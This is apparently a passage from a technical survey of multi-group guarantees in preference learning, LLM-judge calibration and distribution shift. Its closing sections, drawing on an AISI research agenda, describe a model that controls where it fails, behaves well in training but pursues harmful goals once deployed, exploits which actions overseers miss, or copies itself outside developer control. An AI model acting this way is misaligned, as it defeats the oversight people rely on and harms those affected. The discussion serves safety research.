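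Now let the competitor be the best fixed lottery for the group, with average utility W\*, and let W be the policy's average utility in the group. If the exploitability is at most ε, the policy's average margin is at least −ε. Averaging the inequality over the group therefore gives −ε ≤ W − 0.76W\*, or

W ≥ 0.76W\* − ε.

As ε shrinks, the upper bound on distortion in every listed group approaches 1/0.76, or about 1.31. For other values of β, the formula above gives the limit, so GLHF gives each group the guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this factor in general, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences.

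Distortion is lower when groups are informative. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response and the policy is allowed to always give it, the distortion approaches 1. It can even fall below 1. Suppose a population has two equally common types of user, who each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite response and 0 from the other type's. Every fixed lottery has an average utility of 1/2, but a policy that uses each user's type to choose their favourite response achieves 1.

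### Four coffees and six answers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They compared six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured utility from other people's ratings. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the distortion in the worst group, averaged over many runs.

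| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, training for the average person left the worst-off group worse off than no training did. Giving the six answers equal probabilities did badly, partly because two of them were factually wrong.

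The theory explains little of this success. No margin can exceed 1, but with about 3,000 comparisons the exploitability bound is about 0.85 for the whole population and above 1 for small groups. The simulated people also always chose the option they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, and the worst-case distortion is then infinite too. With noisier choices, at β = 4, the theoretical limit is 2.07. GLHF's worst-group distortion was then 1.09 for coffees and 1.06 for answers, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF.

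Brodkey and colleagues describe both studies as exploratory, and they chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. More importantly, the four-coffee setting is much simpler than a chatbot's. GLHF protects only groups that someone has listed, and it learns about one prompt whose possible answers are fixed in advance.

### Protecting the worst-off group

An older approach tries to raise the welfare of whichever group is worst off. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed why a single reward model can fail a minority. They trained reward models on simulated choices from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but 42% of the second group's, which is worse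 than chance.

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group and looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of (min over groups u of the average reward of π in group u),

with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the policy in its favour. In one test, the resulting model beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 60% judged by the minority's. With a single reward model and a majority ten times as large, the figures were 55% and 45%.

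The algorithm needs no group labels. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, refits the models and repeats. It sorted 60 simulated users into their two groups correctly within four rounds. However, the developer must set the number of groups, the groups cannot overlap, and each user must make enough comparisons to reveal a pattern. Gölz and colleagues see "no hope" of finding the groups when users are unlabelled and make only one comparison each.

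Small groups remain a problem because each reward model learns only from its own group's data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use everyone's data to learn features that matter to all groups, such as whether an answer is correct, and then learn only how much weight each group gives them. This version assumes that the developer knows each user's group. The table shows the minority's average score for film reviews, where the minority wanted positive and short text, and for school mathematics, where it wanted detailed explanations:

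| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small. On mathematics, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because they then had enough data and the shared features fitted the minority less well.

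In principle, max-min training protects the worst-off group better than GLHF, which protects every group relative to what was possible for it. Suppose the best possible policy gives patients a utility of 0.4 and students 0.9. A policy that gives both groups 0.4 is optimal by the max-min standard because the minimum cannot rise any further, even though students could have had 0.9. At β = 2 and with enough data, GLHF guarantees students at least 0.69 but patients only 0.30.

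Max-min training also has to compare rewards between groups, but people's choices alone don't make that possible. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group looks worst off. Xiong and Singh (2025) face the same ambiguity in *Projection Optimization*, where they combine rewards for different goals, such as safety and helpfulness, using a family of objectives that ranges from the average to the minimum. They resolve it by assuming that every reward has the same known average under some baseline policy. Making that assumption for groups of people amounts to judging how well off each group already is.

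Some methods do not use groups. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes an objective that can focus on the fraction of annotators who like a response least. Protecting the worst-off tenth of annotators protects every group of at least that size, whether or not anyone has named it. But this requires knowing each annotator's preferences, and one noisy choice per person is not enough to distinguish people the policy serves badly from people who happened to choose the other response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) learns a weighted collection of reward functions. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, functions with 70% of the total weight should give it the higher reward. This preserves minority views without naming the minorities, but it does not show which users hold them.

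### What a guarantee for unlisted groups would need

The next-token theorem covers groups that nobody listed, but it guarantees them only text like the training text. GLHF guarantees a share of the welfare a group could have had, though only to the groups on its list. Extending that welfare guarantee to unlisted groups would first require an efficient auditor.

Auditing a single prompt with fixed responses would be a familiar learning problem. The auditor picks a challenger response, asks users to compare it with the policy's response, and labels each user +1 if the challenger wins and −1 if it loses. A group that the policy serves worse than the challenger has a positive average label, so a weak agnostic learner could search for such a group using the users' features. Auditing a chatbot would require searching over users and prompts together, because the failing group might be less fluent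 writers who ask about drug doses. The challenger would also have to be a policy that can answer every prompt in the group, and if the auditor has none that answers them better, the comparisons will not reveal the failure.

Labels are the next obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens, so a bound that grows with the number of responses is useless. A reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses can generalise to new responses. A developer could multicalibrate its predictions by treating "this user prefers the first response" as a yes/no outcome, but the guarantee would hold only for pairs like those in the data. Training then moves the policy towards responses with high predicted rewards, including some that the reward model overrates. The developer would therefore need fresh comparisons from every large enough group each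 time the policy changed much.

Finally, the guarantee needs a benchmark policy. GLHF uses the best fixed lottery over the candidate responses, but across many prompts the benchmark would have to be a class of policies. As in multi-group learning, a small class may contain no policy that serves some group well, and adding a safe fallback to the class would give every group an absolute minimum. But a larger class makes the auditor's search harder, and the minimum would be lower than for predictors. If referring the user to a human expert had a utility of 0.5 for everyone, and the policy could always do this, GLHF's guarantee at β = 2 would be only about 0.38.

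## Groups outside the class and populations outside the data

Some protection can remain for groups that the class cannot express, for populations that the data barely include, and against failures that someone has deliberately placed where the guarantee is weakest, but each case requires further assumptions.

### Protecting a group that the class cannot express

Developers often use a language model as a judge to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Such judges may favour the response they see first (position bias), the longer response (verbosity bias) or a response from their own model family (family bias). *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on a group, such as all comparisons where the first response is longer. Its method, CaLLM, uses MCGrad to correct the judge's stated confidence that a person would prefer the first response.

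The group functions in CaLLM take as input a representation z, a list of numbers computed from the text, rather than the responses themselves. If z contains no information about which model wrote which response, no function of z can identify the groups for family bias.

The paper proves that such a group can still have some protection. Let the bias on a group g be the largest gap, over all bands of scores, between the judge's average confidence and the rate at which people preferred the first response. Then

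bias(g) ≤ max over bands I of [ατ + Pr(I) · (λφ + ψχ)] / Pr(g and I).

Here α is the multicalibration tolerance and τ is a scale factor of at most 1/2. The other four quantities can differ between bands:

- λ is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that z does not reveal.
- φ is the typical size of the part of group membership that z does not reveal.
- ψ measures how badly a function in the class matches the part of group membership that z does reveal.
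- χ limits how much of the error that z reveals can remain after the correction.

The proof splits both the judge's error and the group membership into a part that z predicts and a hidden part. The bias depends on the average product of error and membership. A hidden part averages to zero among comparisons with the same z, so its product with a predictable part also averages to zero. This leaves the product of the two hidden parts, which is at most λφ on average, and the product of the two predictable parts. If a function in the class matches the predictable part of membership exactly, multicalibration limits the average product of the predictable parts to ατ. Any mismatch adds at most ψχ.

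Because λ and φ are multiplied, the leftover bias is small if either of them is small. Suppose a judge overrates long responses, and one model writes longer responses than the others. If the judge's error depends only on length, and length can be recovered from z, correcting for length also removes the bias towards that model, even though authorship can't be recovered from z.

### What naming a group gains

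Multicalibration cannot help if z captures neither the group nor the error. Suppose people prefer the first response in 80% of the comparisons in a group that makes up a fifth of the data, and in 42.5% of the rest. If z is the same for every comparison, a judge that always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on every function of z, but it is off by 30 percentage points on the group. Here λ is 0.15 and φ is 0.4, so λφ divided by the group's mass is 0.06/0.2 = 0.30, which equals the bias. The paper uses examples of this kind to prove that no valid bound can simply leave out the term λφ.

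If the developer adds group membership to z, φ and ψ become zero, which removes both product terms and leaves a bound of ατ/Pr(g and I). The developer then has to know the group membership of every new comparison, which is easy for groups defined by length or position but may be impossible for groups defined by authorship.

The experiments used five sets of comparisons that people had judged, and Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The representation was the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, compressed to between 4 and 32 numbers, together with the judge's confidence. The table shows a percentage measure of the worst group's calibration error, for verbosity groups and for 1,000 groups that the researchers generated from embeddings without naming them:

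| Dataset | Comparisons | Verbosity, uncorrected | Verbosity, CaLLM | Verbosity, CaLLM with named groups | Unnamed, uncorrected | Unnamed, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 3.3 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| MTBench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 21.7 | 18.8 |

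The correction also raised the judge's agreement with people by an average of 4.6 percentage points, though it helped little on the smallest dataset. CaLLM beat two methods that calibrate only over the whole population, and did so in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias (position, verbosity or family).

Naming the verbosity groups roughly halved the remaining error on the three largest datasets, even though decision trees could already recognise these groups from z with about 90% accuracy. Apparently, the search can fail to make full use of the information about a group even when the representation contains most of it.

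The results for unnamed groups are weaker evidence about groups outside the class, because the researchers built those groups from the same kind of embedding that CaLLM uses. On the two largest datasets, the uncorrected judge and each of the four rival methods had exactly the same error for unnamed groups as for position groups. This would happen if the worst group in both cases were nearly the whole population, so part of the improvement is probably ordinary calibration.

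On PKU, decision trees recognised the position groups no better than chance, but CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3 to 2.8, compared with 2.6 when the groups were named. The paper presents this as a case where CaLLM protected groups without recovering them. But the position groups depend on the alphabetical order of the models that wrote the responses, and in PKU the same model wrote both responses. The groups may therefore be little more than random halves of the data, which calibration over the whole population would protect anyway.

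### Clusters as groups

Group membership may be uncertain even when all the relevant features are available. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) treats groups as clusters that arise in the population itself. It assumes that each person comes from one of k clusters, each with its own distribution of features. Nobody observes which cluster a person comes from, and the features show only how likely each one is. For example, a medical question might have a 70% chance of coming from a nurse and a 30% chance of coming from a patient. One of the paper's two error measures assigns the question entirely to the nurses, while the other counts 0.7 of it towards the nurses' error and 0.3 towards the patients'.

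The obvious method is to find the clusters first and then calibrate the predictions within each. Suppose a system makes T predictions and uses the first n to learn the clusters. It then assigns a fraction of about 1/√n of the remaining people to the wrong cluster, so the total error is about n + T/√n. Setting n to about T^(2/3) minimises the total error, which is then also about T^(2/3). This method also requires the centres of the clusters to be far enough apart.

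Dai and colleagues' algorithm builds a finite list of candidate groups that approximates every plausible clustering, then multicalibrates on all of them, so it doesn't have to choose one clustering. The total error over T predictions grows only as √T, and the clusters can overlap heavily. Ignoring other factors, the two rates give total errors of about 10,000 and 1,000 for a million predictions, or 0.01 and 0.001 per prediction.

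This works under the assumption that the outcome doesn't depend on the cluster once a person's features are known. λ in the CaLLM bound is then zero, so uncertainty about membership does no harm. The assumption can fail for a chatbot. A nurse and a patient might type the same question about a drug dose, and the same answer might be safe for the nurse but dangerous for the patient.

The theory also assumes that the developer knows how many clusters there are and which family of distributions they come from, such as Gaussians, and that no cluster is very rare. With many features, the list of candidate groups can become far too long to use. A failing group need not be a cluster, either.

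### Training on the worst cases

An older approach uses neither group labels nor a group class. In 2018 work cited by Dai and colleagues, Hashimoto and co-authors trained models to do well on whichever parts of the data had high errors. They worried about a feedback loop in which users who get bad results leave, their share of the training data shrinks, and the next model works even worse for them.

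A simple version minimises the average loss over the tenth of the examples with the highest loss. Every group that contains at least a tenth of the data then has an average loss no higher than that average, whether or not anyone can describe the group.

The difficulty is that the worst tenth is chosen with hindsight. If a model gives wrong answers to 30% of prompts, the worst tenth consists entirely of wrong answers, and the limit on every group's error rate is 100%. If the model is wrong on 1% of prompts, the limit is 10%, which also follows from dividing the overall error rate by the group's share of prompts. For yes/no errors, the approach therefore adds nothing to training for average accuracy. With a graded loss, such as log loss, it does change the model, but the examples with the highest losses include unlucky outcomes and wrong labels as well as neglected groups.

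### When a guarantee survives a change of population

A developer may have labelled data from one population (the source) and want to use the predictor on another (the target). Let w(x) be the probability of the input x in the target population divided by its probability in the source population. Suppose the true probability p\*(x) of the outcome is the same in both, and every input in the target population also occurs in the source population. The average error in the target population is then

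E_target[y − p(x)] = Σ_x Pr_target(x) · (p\*(x) − p(x)) = Σ_x Pr_source(x) · w(x) · (p\*(x) − p(x)) = E_source[w(x) · (y − p(x))].

The last expression is a weighted error in the source population, which multiaccuracy controls. If w is never larger than C, and w(x)/C is in the class, the error in the target population is at most Cα. The developer doesn't need to know w or have any data from the target population when training the predictor.

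The earlier predictor gives every prompt a 0.2 chance of a wrong answer, when the true rate is 15% for fluent writers and 65% for less fluent ones. It is right on average if less fluent writers send a tenth of the prompts. If they send half of the prompts in a new country, 40% of the answers there will be wrong. The weight w is then 5 for less fluent writers and about 0.56 for fluent ones. If another predictor's average error on each group, multiplied by that group's share of the source population, is at most 0.01, its average error in the new country is at most 5 × 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.01, which is less than 0.06.

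In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues used this connection to compare multicalibration with propensity scoring. Propensity scoring reweights the labelled data using an estimate of w. Each target population needs its own estimate, so a hospital that shares its results with a hundred other hospitals would need a hundred estimates. Kim and colleagues prove that a single predictor, trained only on the source data, does almost as well on every target population as the best reweighting function in a chosen family. Multiaccuracy is enough for estimating an average. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the idea to making predictions and measuring their uncertainty in populations that nobody has sampled yet.

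The guarantee weakens gradually if w is not in the class. If w is close to some w̃ that is a constant multiple of a function in the class, the additional error is at most the average of |w(x) − w̃(x)| over the source population, because |y − p(x)| is at most 1. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) proves a more general version that also covers quantiles and data from several sources.

They also show that for multicalibration itself to carry over, so that scores remain accurate within groups of the target population, the source guarantee must cover every product of a group function and a reweighting function. For example, if the shift changes the share of less fluent writers and the developer cares about medical questions, the class has to include "medical questions from less fluent writers".

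### Measuring how common something is

Researchers often use a classifier to estimate how common something is, such as insults in a country's online posts. The usual correction for the classifier's errors assumes that its error rates stay the same everywhere.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of insulting posts, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless plain posts and 25% of harmless sarcastic ones. If half of the harmless posts in the calibration data are sarcastic, its false positive rate is 15%. In another country, 90% of the harmless posts are sarcastic, so the rate there is 23%. If 10% of posts in that country are insulting, the classifier flags 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 23% = 29.7% of all posts. Using the old error rates to estimate the share of insulting posts gives (29.7 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 19.6%, almost twice the true 10%.

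Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that multicalibration is enough for an unbiased estimate when only the mix of inputs changes. In their simulation, standard methods became more biased as the change grew, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment in different US states from census survey data and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They stress that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the populations may differ.

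Ordinary calibration is not enough, because the outcome rate at a given score can change even when the true probability for each input does not. In the example with less fluent writers, a score of 0.2 means an error rate of 20% in the old population and 40% in the new one. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) notes that methods relying on a stable link between scores and outcomes need an additional assumption. Multicalibration instead requires the class to contain the relevant reweighting.

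### Inputs that nobody sampled

The derivation fails if some inputs occur only in the target population, because w would have to be infinite for them. Suppose Quechua speakers send a fifth of the prompts in a new country and none of the prompts in the source data. The predictor could be completely wrong about all of their prompts, which would contribute up to 0.2 to the average error.

Inputs that are very rare in the source data cause a milder form of the problem. If Quechua speakers send 0.1% of the source prompts, w is 200. To keep the target error below 0.05, the developer needs a tolerance α of 0.00025 on the source data, which is expensive to reach because rare groups require so much labelling. Labelling a few hundred prompts from the new country would be much cheaper.

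A developer can at least detect this problem without labels, by comparing prompts from the two populations to see which kinds are new or much more common. The developer can then collect labels for those kinds of prompt or withhold answers to them.

### Outcomes that change for the same inputs

Unlabelled data may not reveal that the outcomes for a given input have changed. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a cough and 10% of people without flu do. When 5% of the population has flu, 30% of people with a cough have flu. If an epidemic raises the population's flu rate to 20%, that share rises to 67%. A predictor that was perfectly calibrated for coughing patients in every group before the epidemic would then underestimate their risk by more than half.

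In this example the disease causes the symptom, so the chance of the symptom given the disease stays constant. The derivation for multicalibration instead assumes that the chance of the outcome given the input stays constant. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* argues that the right assumption depends on how the data arise.

Methods for correcting a language model judge face the same choice. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that subtracting the judge's average error on a sample labelled by people gives a biased result if the true accuracy differs between that sample and the new responses. The paper's method instead estimates separately how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect responses. It remains unbiased if the share of correct responses changes but those two rates stay the same. The rates do change if, as with the sarcastic posts, the new responses include more of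 a kind that the judge more often gets wrong.

If prevalence changes differently in each group, predictions that were equally accurate for all groups may no longer be. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested several training methods under such changes, and the difference in average bias between groups grew with every method. When only the prevalence has changed, the correction is simple. In the flu example, multiplying each patient's odds of flu by (0.20/0.80)/(0.05/0.95) = 4.75 turns a prediction of 30% into 67%. But this requires knowing the new prevalence in every group, which usually means collecting new labels.

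### Failures placed on purpose

People can also change the mix of inputs deliberately. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts. An attacker who tries 30,000 different such prompts has about a 95% chance of finding one that fails, and can then reuse it or publish it. The failure rate among the attacker's later prompts may be close to 100%, even though the one-in-10,000 estimate was correct for ordinary use.

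A capable model might also be able to choose where it fails. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to prove that certain training methods make a model honest, such as debate, a training game designed so that honest and accurate answers win. AISI expects such proofs to guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Learning theory usually treats the remaining cases as random, but AISI says the worst case for safety is that "a sufficiently advanced AI model could strategically control the failures".

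Suppose a model handles a million tasks a day, 100 of which could cause serious harm, and ε is 0.001. The guarantee allows 1,000 failures a day. If those failures are spread randomly across tasks, a dangerous task fails about once every ten days. A model that failed on all 100 dangerous tasks and no others would have a failure rate of 0.0001, a tenth of what the guarantee allows.

The dangerous tasks make up only 0.01% of the data, so multicalibration on a general class of groups would hardly limit the errors on them. A developer who can name the dangerous tasks could test them separately. If 300 of them produced no failures, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate on such tasks was below 1%.

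This assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda, considers a model that is indistinguishable from a well-behaved one during training but pursues harmful goals once deployed. Such a model's failures could also follow a rule too complex for any function in the class to capture, such as a pseudorandom function with a secret key.

AISI lists several possible responses as open research problems. One is to continue training the model while it is in use, so that it adapts to new inputs. The available theory bounds only the average error, so a single disastrous failure remains possible.

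Another approach is to apply such training methods to candidate actions before the model carries them out. If an overseer rejects a harmful action, the failure does no damage and provides a new training example. Suppose the overseer misses 1% of harmful actions. Of 1,000 attempts, about 10 would get through if the model could not predict which ones the overseer would miss, but all 1,000 might if it could.

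Letting the model decline to answer has a similar weakness. It reduces harm when the uncertain cases are also the dangerous ones, but a model that failed deliberately could do so where it appeared confident. AISI also notes that declining difficult prompts removes the model's responses to them from training.

Restricting what a model can do in the failing cases is more robust, because the limit on harm does not depend on where the failures fall. If no single action can cost more than £100, 1,000 failures cost at most £100,000, whichever tasks the model chooses. This assumes that the restriction holds for every action and that the harms from different failures add up. It would not cover a model that used one failure to copy itself outside the developer's control, a case AISI mentions.

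AISI also proposes using information inside the model to search for the contexts in which it would behave badly. This would address the main weakness of an outside auditor, because a model that fails selectively must contain the rule for when to fail, including any secret key. The developer could then train the model on those contexts. AISI does not assume that such a search is feasible, and asks whether it is possible even in a simplified mathematical setting.

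The people who supervise a model also make mistakes, and a model could exploit those mistakes. AISI suggests assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions they answer, then checking whether the worst possible choice of those questions would change the conclusion. Suppose 100 people each make one judgment and up to five of them are wrong. A majority of 60 to 40 is safe, because correcting five votes leaves it at 55 to 45. But if the conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, one mistake can overturn it, and the procedure should report that the answer is uncertain. The check still requires assuming a limit on how often people are wrong.
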